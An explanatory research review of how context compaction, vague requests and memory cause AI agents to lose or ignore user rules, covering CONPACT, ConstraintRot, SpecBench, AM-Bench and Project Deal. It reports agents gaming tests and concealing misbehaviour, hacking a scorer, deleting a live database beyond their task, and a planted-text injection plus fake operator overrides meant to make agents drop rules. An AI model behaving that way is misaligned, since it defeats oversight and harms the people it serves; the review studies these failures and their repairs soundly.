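In August 2026, Wang and colleagues released a larger set of tests called CONPACT. It uses 50 long histories from each of three kinds of work. The standard test inserts one of 15 rules into the first user message, and then a program called a compactor shortens the history from about 100,000 tokens to a few hundred. GPT-5.4 checks whether the shortened version still contains the rule. A human who judged 50 of the same cases without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts agreed with all of them.

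On average, 17 per cent of the rules survived across eight compactors, but results varied widely. One of the compactors keeps only the last five turns, and another deletes individual words. The table shows the share that survived under five of the eight.

| Compactor | Tool use | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns only | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
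| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

OpenClaw's prompt includes an instruction to write a separate list of constraints and preferences, and Anthropic's does not. The list helped both models with tool use and research, but not with chat. GPT-5.4-mini had longer histories, at about 220,000 tokens, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the others.

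The chat results probably exaggerate the problem. Wang and colleagues joined an average of 128 separate conversations to reach 100,000 tokens, and a summariser could easily mistake a rule in the first one for a leftover from an old topic. But the 100,000-token research histories are single, continuous jobs, and the openly available models still lost at least 80 per cent of the rules in them. The researchers also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. No compactor kept more than 28.6 per cent of those.

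How many instructions survive depends heavily on how far the summary has to shrink the history. The survival rate reached about 90 per cent for tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew. The summaries hardly grew, and at 100,000 tokens the histories were on average 182 times as long as their summaries.

Chen (2026) found a similar effect in *Governance Decay*. The paper's benchmark, ConstraintRot, gives an agent a rule, adds other work, summarises the history and then makes a request that the rule forbids. Cutting the summary from 300 words to 15 reduced rule survival from 88 to 23 per cent and raised the violation rate from 7 to 28 per cent.

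Chen's histories were short (one had 5,900 tokens), so a 15-word summary is less unrealistic than it may sound. If that length was typical, and three words take about four tokens, the 300-word summary shortens a history by about 15 to 1 and the 15-word summary by about 300 to 1. The average reduction in CONPACT's longest histories lies between these two ratios.

A rule's position also affects whether it survives. In tool-use histories summarised by gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt, 36 per cent of rules survived when they came in the first message, 57 per cent in the middle and 80 per cent in the last message. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the rule and the request for a summary, which comes at the end. People often state standing rules at the start, where the fewest survived. In a similar test, calling a rule important raised survival from 24 to 38 per cent,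 so most of the emphasised rules were still lost.

Chen compacted much earlier than many products would, as did Salle and colleagues, who set thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens even for models with windows of about a million. Most agent software waits until the window is 90 to 95 per cent full. Early compaction means more summaries in each job and more chances to lose a rule, but each summary has less to leave out. CONPACT's results suggest that a single summary of a nearly full million-token window could lose more than any one of the earlier summaries. Wang and colleagues measured single compactions, so they could not say which schedule is better over a whole job.

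### Which instructions go missing

Compaction at 182 to 1 has to remove nearly every sentence, and CONPACT does not measure how many goals survive. The low survival rates therefore don't by themselves show that compaction favours goals over rules. Salle and colleagues compared the two more directly, using 44 real sessions between programmers and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Claude Sonnet 5 listed 269 instructions that were still in force before a compaction. It then judged whether the next summary preserved each one, and separately sorted them by type. The examples in the table are illustrative.

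| Type of instruction | Example | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | "Add a warning when the disk is full" | 6.2% |
| How to work | "Pause for my review after each step" | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | "Don't touch the login code" | 36.8% |
| All 269 instructions | | 19% |

The summaries dropped 14 of the 39 instructions about how to work, a rate about six times as high as for instructions about what to build, where they dropped 6 of 96. If the loss were random, each type would have lost about 19 per cent, or about 7 instructions about how to work and 18 about what to build.

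The exact rates depend on the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company, was stricter and counted 24.5 per cent of instructions as lost. It agreed with Claude on 89 per cent of the verdicts and found the same difference between types, although it reversed the order of the two types with the highest losses. The sample is also small, with 44 sessions and an average of about six instructions from each.

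The difference makes sense because a requested feature leaves traces in the work. A summary that mentions a finished disk warning also preserves the instruction to build one. But an agent that obeys "don't touch the login code" produces nothing that would lead a summariser to include the rule.

In CONPACT, rules about how to work, such as "always do a web search before answering", also tended to survive least. Rules for choosing between equally good answers, such as using metric units, tended to survive best. This ranking is much less certain than the contrast in the coding sessions, because there were only three rules of each type and some compactors and kinds of work didn't follow it.

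Salle and colleagues also tracked a fixed set of rules through repeated compactions. In the ProgramBench benchmark, an agent has to rebuild a program that it can run but whose source code it cannot see. The task sets three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and an original implementation. The summarisation prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but on average the first summary lacked about one of the three rules and the tenth lacked about two.

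| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

These differences make the increase from one rule to two harder to interpret. At the lowest threshold, across all the benchmarks, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five. The models that lose the most rules therefore probably count for more in the averages for later summaries, and some of the increase may come from this changing mix. The rest is consistent with each summary building on the last one. The data cover only three programs. A model judged these summaries too, and one researcher checked 110 of them. When they disagreed, the model had usually counted a rule as present and the researcher had not, so the true loss may be slightly higher.

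Chen had three models act on one another's summaries to test whether the model that writes the summary matters more than the one that acts on it. The table shows how often the acting model broke a rule.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke few rules when working from its own summaries but many when working from the other models' summaries. It seems to have done well mainly because its summaries kept the rules. Each figure comes from only 15 sessions, so small differences in the table mean little, but the advantage of GLM's summaries is large.

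### When a missing rule changes what the agent does

A missing rule, like the sweet-maker's syrup price, matters only if knowing it would have changed a later decision.

Chen designed every session so that the rule would apply. In one, a company forbids email to outsiders, and a user then asks the agent to send a contract draft to an outside lawyer. He tested seven models on nine such tasks, three times each. No model broke a rule while the full rule was in its context. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30 per cent of sessions, compared with 47 per cent when nobody had stated a rule.

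A further test shows that leaving a rule out of a summary can cause an agent to break it. GLM broke the rule in 60 per cent of sessions when it worked from a summary without the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back. This is close to a direct measurement of specification loss, because the two summaries differed only in that rule.

Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write emails in English. The increase was only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number.

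This contrast could appear even if summaries dropped safety norms as often as the organisation's own rules. Chen's comparison counts violations, and a model may refuse to disclose the number because of its training, whatever the summary contains. If the summary drops the organisation's own rule, the model has no other source for it.

Agents also stop following rules over a long job for reasons other than compaction. In one CONPACT test, Wang and colleagues let a model respond freely and use tools, and measured how often it complied with six of the rules.

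| What the model received | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Full history, no rule | 28% |
| Full history, including the rule | 73% |
| Summary of the history that included the rule | 32% |
| Summary, followed by the rule | 99.7% |

The model sometimes failed to follow a rule that was still in its full history, which is not specification loss as defined here. But the rule raised compliance by 46 points, and compaction removed about nine tenths of that gain.

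Salle and colleagues found much weaker evidence of the same effect in tasks that weren't designed to tempt the agent. In ProgramBench, they checked each rule after each compaction, leaving out runs that had broken a rule before the first compaction. Before the next compaction or the end of the run, agents broke 23 of 3,940 rules missing from the summary (0.6 per cent) and 3 of 1,040 rules still in it (0.3 per cent). The difference could easily be chance. Of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule, 10 had done so before any compaction, so a summary can't have caused those violations.

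The real coding sessions gave a similar result. Half of the missing instructions never became relevant again. The agent violated 7 of the 24 that did (29 per cent), compared with 26 of 137 preserved instructions (19 per cent). This difference could also be due to chance.

If the difference is real, the effect on a typical instruction is

extra chance of violation = chance of loss × chance that it matters later × increase in violations,

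which is about 0.18 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.9 per cent. That amounts to two or three extra violations among the 269 instructions. The effect is much larger in ConstraintRot, partly because the rule always matters later. For a principal, the cost of a violation matters as well. An extra violation for every hundred instructions may be tolerable if the agent forgets to split its work into steps, but not if it deletes emails or changes a customer database.

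### Why benchmarks can miss the loss

Salle and colleagues ran agents on three benchmarks of long technical jobs. The compaction threshold made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models with the largest windows that compacted often enough to judge, even though GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, scored about 0.60 at higher thresholds but 0.38 at the lowest on a benchmark that asks agents to replicate research papers.

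With only a few tasks from each benchmark and two runs per setting, small effects could have gone unnoticed. The scores could also have stayed stable because the goal of each job doesn't change and the agent saves its work in files. After a compaction, it can open those files and work out what it was building, but it can't recover the rules that way unless someone has also written them in a file.

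A score for finished work also may not show whether the agent broke any rules. In ProgramBench, an agent that downloads the original program's source code may pass more of the tests than one that obeys the rules. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for compaction, likewise measures whether the agent can finish its original task from the shortened record. This is a sensible test of continuity, but an agent can pass it while ignoring a side constraint unless the task's own scoring checks for that constraint.

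Salle and colleagues rescored their runs on two benchmarks, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. Under the original scoring, runs stayed within 0.07 of the average for their task, however many compactions they had. Under the new scoring, they fell from 0.03 below the average with no compactions to 0.28 below it with 32 or more. These results don't prove that compaction caused the violations, because there were few violations and runs with more compactions are also longer, which gives an agent more time to break a rule. But they do show that scores can stay stable while agents break more rules.

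Even a benchmark that penalises violations can miss the loss if its tasks are too short to trigger compaction. Yue's test inbox was probably too small to trigger it. A benchmark can also miss the loss if the rule never matters after the summary, or if models would follow the rule from training anyway. To detect the loss, a benchmark needs long jobs, rules specific to one principal, and later steps where breaking a rule would be the easiest way to continue.

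## Whether more capable agents fill the gaps or exploit them

Leaving a rule out of a summary does no harm if the agent can work out what the principal would have wanted. Optimists about delegation expect more capable models to do this more often, because understanding people is part of being capable. Pessimists expect them to find more ways to satisfy the wording of a request without achieving its purpose.

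Both could be right. In the flight example, taking "cheapest" literally costs the traveller $130 with the narrow search and $720 with the wide one. If an agent reads the word literally half the time and otherwise books B, its average regret is $65 with the narrow search and $360 with the wide. To keep the average at $65 with the wide search, it could read the word literally only 9 per cent of the time. An agent that understands people better than its predecessor can therefore still do more damage, if the range of options it can find has grown faster than its understanding.

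### Absent, misread and disregarded information

Suppose the traveller would never accept more than 30 hours in transit, but the agent books the 70-hour itinerary. This could happen in three ways.

| Information about the limit | What happened | Would a fuller request have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | She never mentioned a limit | Yes |
| Misread | She wrote "under 30 hours", and the agent counted only time in the air | Perhaps, with clearer wording |
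| Disregarded | The agent noted the limit correctly and booked D anyway | No |

Only missing information causes specification loss. The term "disregarded" covers both oversight and deliberate violation, because observers often cannot tell from an agent's behaviour which one occurred.

Some cases fall between absent and misread information, because the request leaves out something the agent could have looked up. The traveller's request may not mention a limit, but her calendar may show a meeting the morning after she lands. If the agent could have opened the calendar and didn't, a more competent agent would have done better with the same request.

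### From a boat race to coding agents

Early cases suggest that more capable agents exploit the gaps. OpenAI's boat-racing agent circled for points in the game CoastRunners instead of finishing the race. In 2022, Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents could score higher on the proxy reward and lower on the true one. These agents learned only from a score, so the boat-racing agent had no information that its designers wanted it to finish. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people want from a race, so the early results may not carry over to them.

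Coding agents are a closer case, because developers often judge their work by whether it passes automated tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 programs, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Each agent received a written specification and tests that mostly check the program's features one at a time. The researchers withheld other tests that use the features together. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering results separately, while a hidden test may combine all three in one query. The specification already requires everything in the hidden tests.

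Nearly all the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones. The gap was smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, but even the strongest models had one. This supports the optimists, since stronger models came closer to meeting the specification. But giving an agent more rounds of revision did not reliably shrink the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. Better models and longer searches therefore had different effects, as understanding and reach do in the flight example. The gap also tended to grow with the size of the program. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for some over 25,000.

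Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. That label seems too broad. An agent that builds each feature properly but can't make them work together may have reached the limit of its ability. The label better fits the agent that wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. Neither case is specification loss, because the agents had the full specification.

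Other results suggest that training and task difficulty affect how often models cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploits in 13.9 per cent of runs by DeepSeek-R1-Zero and none by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5. The Claude models also completed more tasks than GPT-4o, which had an exploit rate of 0.9 per cent, so doing well did not depend on cheating. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that models rarely attempt shortcuts on easy problems, and that more models tend to attempt them on harder ones. A more capable model may therefore cheat less on a given task because it can do the task. But people also give more capable models harder tasks, which could cancel the improvement.

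Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted them as failures | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
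| Left them out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Counted them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Its definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs in the test environment, which the instructions may not have mentioned, and using strategies the task disallows, which means ignoring information the model was given. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so missing information may explain some cases. But it also reports that the model concealed misbehaviour, which is hard to explain if the model had no indication that anyone would object.

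In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident and found that much of the agents' effort seemed to be aimed at the scorer of the test they were taking (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### Requests that leave something out

The optimists' main claim is that better models fill in what a request omits. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested this with 205 simulated requests to an iPhone assistant. In one, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that each can listen to a podcast through one earbud. In stereo each person would hear only one channel, and the phone's balance setting also favours the right ear, so connecting the AirPods is not enough. In the paper's transcript, the agent also checks the audio settings, switches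 to mono, centres the balance and restarts the podcast, although the user had asked only for the connection.

An agent passed a scenario only if it met every requirement, stated or not. GPT-5.2-pro did best of the 16 models, passing 48.3 per cent of scenarios. In all five pairs of models from the same generation, the larger or more powerful model did better.

| Weaker model | Scenarios passed | Stronger model | Scenarios passed |
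|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.8% | GPT-OSS-120B | 16.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.2% | Llama 4 Maverick | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.3% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.2% | Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.7% | GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% |

Each figure has a margin of error of 4 to 7 points, so some of these differences could be due to chance, but all five are in the same direction. Newer versions did not always do better. GPT-5 passed 44.9 per cent, GPT-5.1 only 20.5 per cent, and GPT-5.2 33.7 per cent. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter suggest that the skill may depend more on what developers emphasise in training than on general capability.

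The pass rates underestimate how well these models handle everyday requests, because the researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. Many of the failures are also not quite specification loss, because the agent could have discovered what it was missing. The researchers looked closely at 156 such runs, in which the agent met only some of the requirements. A common mistake was acting without checking, for instance, the calendar or the current settings. Better agents can fix this without any change in how people write requests.

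An agent can't look up a rule that isn't recorded anywhere it can see. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed different kinds of information from 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder or reporting on an access log, and ran each version with five models and four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). The table shows the averages. "Rules" means the restrictions in the full version of the task, whether or not the agent had seen them.

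| What the task description left out | Completed the task | Kept to the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Key sources or other context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents given the full description almost always followed the rules, so they were able and willing to do so. When the restrictions were left out, every run that completed the task broke at least one of them, which is strong evidence of specification loss. This loss can be hard to see because agents without the restrictions finished as often as those given the full description, whereas agents without the goal usually failed to finish. Automatic summaries tend to keep goals and drop rules, so they lose the information that agents least need to finish a task.

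The tasks were also unusually tempting because Huang and colleagues supplied tools that opened protected information or went beyond what the task allowed. A person who had never heard of the restrictions might have used some of those tools too. The near-total failure shows what can happen when agents are able to do something forbidden and nobody has told them it is forbidden, but not how often that happens in ordinary work.

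Of the five models, the two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Luna, did best with full descriptions but came fourth and fifth on average when something was vague or missing. However, an agent that stopped to ask a question got no reply and its task counted as unfinished, so the ranking penalizes sensible pauses as well as bad guesses. The results for missing restrictions are easier to interpret. Sol and Luna completed 6 to 7 points more tasks than with the full description, always breaking a rule, while the two DeepSeek models completed 6 to 7 points fewer.

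Agents also go ahead when they don't know exactly what to act on. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested five combinations of model and agent software on 69 kinds of maintenance job, such as deleting an old branch of code or undoing a software release. They wrote each request in 32 ways while keeping the system and the correct action the same. Some versions named the exact object, while others used a phrase like "the old one" when several objects fit that description. The agents could act without asking for permission.

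Depending on the combination, 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs affected the wrong object or went further than the job required. The paper describes this once as a share of all runs and once as a share of runs in which the agent acted. Three quarters of the requests were deliberately unclear about the object, so the rate for ordinary requests is probably lower. Ji and colleagues also cite a real incident from 2026 at PocketOS, whose system car-rental businesses relied on. An agent was working on a test version of the system, but its instructions did not confine it to that version, and it reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups.

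Some requests also indicated that the action would change a shared or live system, where a mistake would affect other people and be irreversible. This warning made the agents barely less likely to act. It was in the request, so the agents either misread or disregarded it. A more complete summary would have helped only if it also specified which object the user meant.

### Preferences that an agent remembers but does not use

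Assistants that store what users tell them should have to guess less often, but they may remember a preference and still fail to act on it. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, July 2026) gives the example of a user who has an assistant polish an email that mentions a peanut allergy. The assistant stores the allergy but later recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

The researchers built conversation histories for 50 invented users and tested 1,000 of their preferences on 16 systems. For each preference, they asked a direct question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?", and separately set a task in which the preference should matter, such as planning a spring picnic. The utilisation rate is the share of correctly recalled preferences that the system also took into account in the task:

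utilisation rate = (recalled and used) / (recalled and used + recalled but not used).

With the whole history in context, the average rate was 16 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 32 per cent for GPT-4o, 57 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash and about two thirds for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, the best system in the study. The histories averaged about 30,000 tokens, which fits easily into all four models' context windows. The differences therefore probably reflect how well the models use what they have read, and they support the optimists' view. But even the best model left about a third of what it remembered unused. Across the systems, the rates were lowest for preferences about health and therapy.

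The scoring may exaggerate the problem. A system passed the task only if its answer accounted for the preference better than the same model's answer without memory. If the model's ordinary answer already suited the user, remembering the preference could not improve it much.

Feng and colleagues also traced the causes of failure in Mem0, a memory system that extracts facts from conversations and supplies them to a model, here GPT-4o-mini. For 722 cases in which the system recalled a preference but failed to use it, they gave the model the original passage of conversation. If that didn't help, they gave it the preference in plain words. This separates cases where the information was missing when the model acted from cases where the model misread or disregarded it.

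| How the user had expressed the preference | Absent: the passage was enough | Misread: only plain words were enough | Disregarded: neither was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| In passing | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Only through behaviour | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |
| All 722 cases | 30.7% | 53.0% | 16.2% |

By this count, specification loss explains about three in ten failures. The true share may be smaller, because giving a model one relevant passage also draws its attention to that passage. GPT-4o-mini is also an old and fairly weak model, and a stronger one would probably misread fewer passages. How the user had expressed a preference made little difference to how often the model disregarded it.

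### When an agent infers too much

An agent can also give too much weight to what it knows about a user. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, September 2026) gave 13 models access to the profiles or inboxes of 32 invented people, half of them wealthy and half in financial trouble. The models recommended flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance and doctoral programmes, always from the same lists of 200 options. When wealthier and poorer users made the same request, eight models consistently recommended more expensive options to the wealthier ones.

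Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect. The flights it recommended to wealthy users cost $198 more on average, and the insurance cost $284 more a month. This is not necessarily a failure, because a request such as "I have a meeting in Chicago" leaves open how much comfort the user wants, and a wealthy user may well want more. The researchers measured prices but not user satisfaction, so they don't claim to know whether the advice was worse.

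The results are harder to defend when users asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, a gap of $208. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. Users had said what they wanted, so this is not specification loss. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the model may take "cheapest" to mean cheap for someone with the user's money, which would be a misreading. A fixed price limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

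Opus 4.8 thus relied heavily on a user's wealth in general but mostly set it aside when the user asked for the cheapest option, which is roughly what the optimists would expect of a capable agent. But on the flight to Washington, an agent would have served the traveller better by looking past the word "cheapest" and booking B. Doing the same for a user who means exactly what she wrote is harmful, and an agent that sees only the word "cheapest" and a large bank balance can't be sure which kind of user it has.

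Partial information made the problem worse. When Opus 4.8 could open only two emails, the gap in flight prices was $248, compared with $59 when it could open the whole inbox. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was $175 with two emails and $91 with the whole inbox, and in 97 per cent of its two-email trials it opened the two emails about money first. A small selection of someone's emails can therefore be a misleading summary even if every email in it is accurate. Withholding financial information removed most of the gap, but withholding employment or health information usually did not, and sometimes widened it.

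### Project Deal

Those users were invented, so nobody could say whether an agent had served them well. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 of the company's employees let AI agents trade their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The answers went into a system prompt, the standing instructions for that person's agent. The agents then bargained with one another on the company's messaging platform and could not consult the people they represented.

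Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two of them, while in the other two each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Only one market, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants were broadly satisfied with how their agents represented them.

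In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference is 12 to 13 per cent of the average price of $20.05. In one case, the same buyer and seller agreed on $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was. Each person's instructions were the same for both models, so these gaps reflect bargaining skill and possibly a better reading of the instructions, but no extra information from the person.

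People with the weaker agent mostly did not notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Haiku at 4.06 and deals made by Opus at 4.05. They also ranked their results from all four markets without knowing which model had represented them in each. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results. That split could easily be chance, but with so few people, a moderate preference for Opus could also have gone undetected. A difference of a few dollars per item may not have mattered much to employees of an AI company who had volunteered for an experiment.

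Instructions to bargain hard apparently made little difference. Participants who gave them did not sell significantly more items or pay less. They sold items for about $6 more, but mostly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews, which gave the agent information it could act on.

One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already had. It evidently judged his taste well but seems not to have known that he owned one. A better negotiator without that information could have bought him the same snowboard for less.

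## Whether the loss can be noticed and repaired at low cost

In Project Deal, an agent that could not ask its principal what he already owned bought him a second, identical snowboard. One short question would have prevented the purchase, if the agent had been able to ask it and had thought to. In other cases, the principal has already told the agent what it needs to know, but a summary has left it out. These losses are the easiest to repair because the agent can recover the information without asking the principal again.

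### Keeping rules out of the summary

The obvious repair is to tell the summarising model to keep standing rules. Wang and colleagues added this instruction to Anthropic's prompt and tested it on CONPACT's chat histories, where rules survive least. The share of rules that survived rose from 1.3 to 24.8 per cent with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 per cent with Qwen3, a smaller model, but most rules were still lost with both models.

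A second method, which does not rely on the summariser to preserve the rules, worked much better. A small language model reads each message from the user as it arrives. It looks for instructions that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later, and adds them to a separate list. After a compaction, the software attaches the whole list to the end of the summary. The table gives averages over several compactors.

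| Kind of work | Rules kept by the summary | Rules kept by the list | Compliance, summary alone | Compliance, list added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Web research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

Compliance here means picking the better of two possible responses. A model that hadn't been shown the rule did this about half the time, so the summary alone helped very little. The list is also quick to make, since reading all the user's messages in a 100,000-token history took at most 13 seconds.

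These results probably overstate how well the method works. The planted rules began with "For the rest of this session", which explicitly states the property that the small model is meant to detect, and people seldom write that way. The model is also instructed to discard doubtful cases, and it reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a rule in a policy document that the agent had opened. It did worst on rules about actions, such as showing the user a draft before sending it. It kept 88.2 per cent of those, and losing them is likely to do the most harm. Because the update step only adds rules and skips duplicates, a rule that the user later withdraws could stay on the list.

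Chen tested a similar repair called pinning. The software stores the exact words of a rule outside the history, puts them back after every compaction and checks that they are still in force. In the main test, no model broke a pinned rule, while models broke rules in 30 per cent of sessions after ordinary compaction. The pinned text took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5 per cent of a 10,000-token history.

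A rule that is always in view might make an agent refuse too often, so Chen also gave three models requests that the rules allowed, such as an email to a colleague or a purchase under the spending limit. The models completed 99 per cent of these requests with the rule pinned and 90 per cent with it somewhere in the full history.

The principal can sometimes get the same protection without extra work. Some software never summarises the system prompt, and rules placed there were violated no more often after compaction, while the violation rate for the same rules in a user's message rose by 50 percentage points. A compactor that keeps the oldest turn word for word also prevented every violation. But people who use someone else's product often can't edit its system prompt, and keeping the oldest turn doesn't protect a rule given later.

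An attacker can also cause rules to be dropped. Chen planted text in documents that the agent would read, asking the summariser to drop policy notes to save space. Violation rates across three models were then 60 to 95 per cent, compared with 40 to 85 per cent when the document contained no such request. Pinning the rules kept violations at zero against two simpler attacks. But a recent message that falsely claimed to come from the operator and to replace the pinned rules produced violations in 17 per cent of sessions. Adding a label stating that nothing in the conversation could override the rules only reduced this to 10 per cent. Chen argues that a model can't reliably distinguish an operator from an impostor when both reach it as text, so a full repair needs a trusted channel outside the conversation.

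An alternative to picking out rules is to save everything. Salle and colleagues had the software copy the full history to a file before each compaction and give the file's location in the summary. Scores were no better than with ordinary summaries on any of the three benchmarks. On the benchmark in which agents replicate research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

Those scores measure finished work, so they don't show whether an agent would have recovered a lost rule from the file. That seems doubtful, because an agent that no longer knows it was told to leave the login code alone has no reason to search a very long file for that instruction. Pinning works even if the agent doesn't suspect that anything is missing.

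Both repairs need a rule that somebody can quote, and Chen leaves implicit constraints out of scope. Neither repair can make an agent obey the rule, and in the simulated inbox some deletions continued even after a reminder.

### What a question is worth

If the principal never stated a preference, the agent can ask about it. It should ask if the answer would remove enough regret.

Suppose the agent has found only itineraries A ($900, 38 hours) and B ($1,050, 24 hours), and assigns equal probability to the traveller valuing each hour saved at $0 or at $20.

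| Booking | Regret if an hour is worth $0 | Regret if an hour is worth $20 | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $130 | $65 |
| B | $150 | $0 | $75 |

Without asking, the agent does best to book A, at an expected regret of $65. A question that settles the matter brings this to zero, so it is worth up to $65. If the answer takes three minutes of her time at $20 an hour, it costs her $1. In general,

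value of a question = lowest expected regret before the answer − average lowest expected regret after it.

The question is worth less if her answer is unreliable. If her reply is right nine times in ten, an average regret of $14 remains and the question is worth $51. A confident agent also gains less by asking. If it is 95 per cent sure that she doesn't mind the hours, booking A has an expected regret of $6.50, and no question about her time can be worth more than that.

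A wider search makes the question more valuable. If the search also finds the 70-hour itinerary D at $850, A is still the best guess at even odds, but its expected regret rises to $90. A is $50 worse than D if she doesn't mind the hours, and still $130 worse than B if she does.

The wording of the question matters too. Asking "Would you pay $150 to arrive 14 hours sooner?" settles this booking, but the agent learns only whether an hour is worth more or less than $10.71 to her. Asking what an hour is worth would help with every later trip, if she could answer. People in Ellis and Huang's experiment could barely tell whether their prompts or their past choices would guide an agent better, so a choice between two concrete options is probably the safer question.

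Interruptions add up over a long job. Suppose an agent faces 200 small decisions, each with an expected regret of 50 cents. Asking about every one at $1 a time would cost $200 to save at most $100. The agent should guess on most of them and save its questions for the few large decisions, or for a preference that affects many decisions.

Experiments from 2026 suggest that agents are not yet good at asking for the facts they lack. In Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, models that had to ask for missing facts produced far more infeasible plans than when they were given every fact, so they missed most of the benefit that good questions could have brought. Asking about everything would have wasted some questions, since some of the missing facts would not have changed the plan.

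When several objects matched "the old one", the coding agents that Ji and colleagues tested could simply have listed the candidates and asked which one the user meant. Instead, they often guessed wrong.

A question also helps only if the agent waits for the reply. In the simulated inbox, the agent that asked for confirmation while already deleting emails went on to remove eight of them. Scoring can discourage waiting if it counts a pause for a question against the agent, as AM-Bench does. Developers who trained agents on such scores would teach them to guess.

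### Treating the instruction as evidence

When nobody is available to answer, an agent can still take the instruction less literally. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed that an agent should treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence about what she wanted. They assume that she chose a reward that worked well in the situations she had in mind. In symbols,

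P(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(*β* × *V*),

where *V* is how good the resulting behaviour is, by the true objective, in the situations the designer was thinking of, and *β* measures how reliably she picks a good reward. Bayes' rule then turns the objective she stated into a probability for each objective she might really have.

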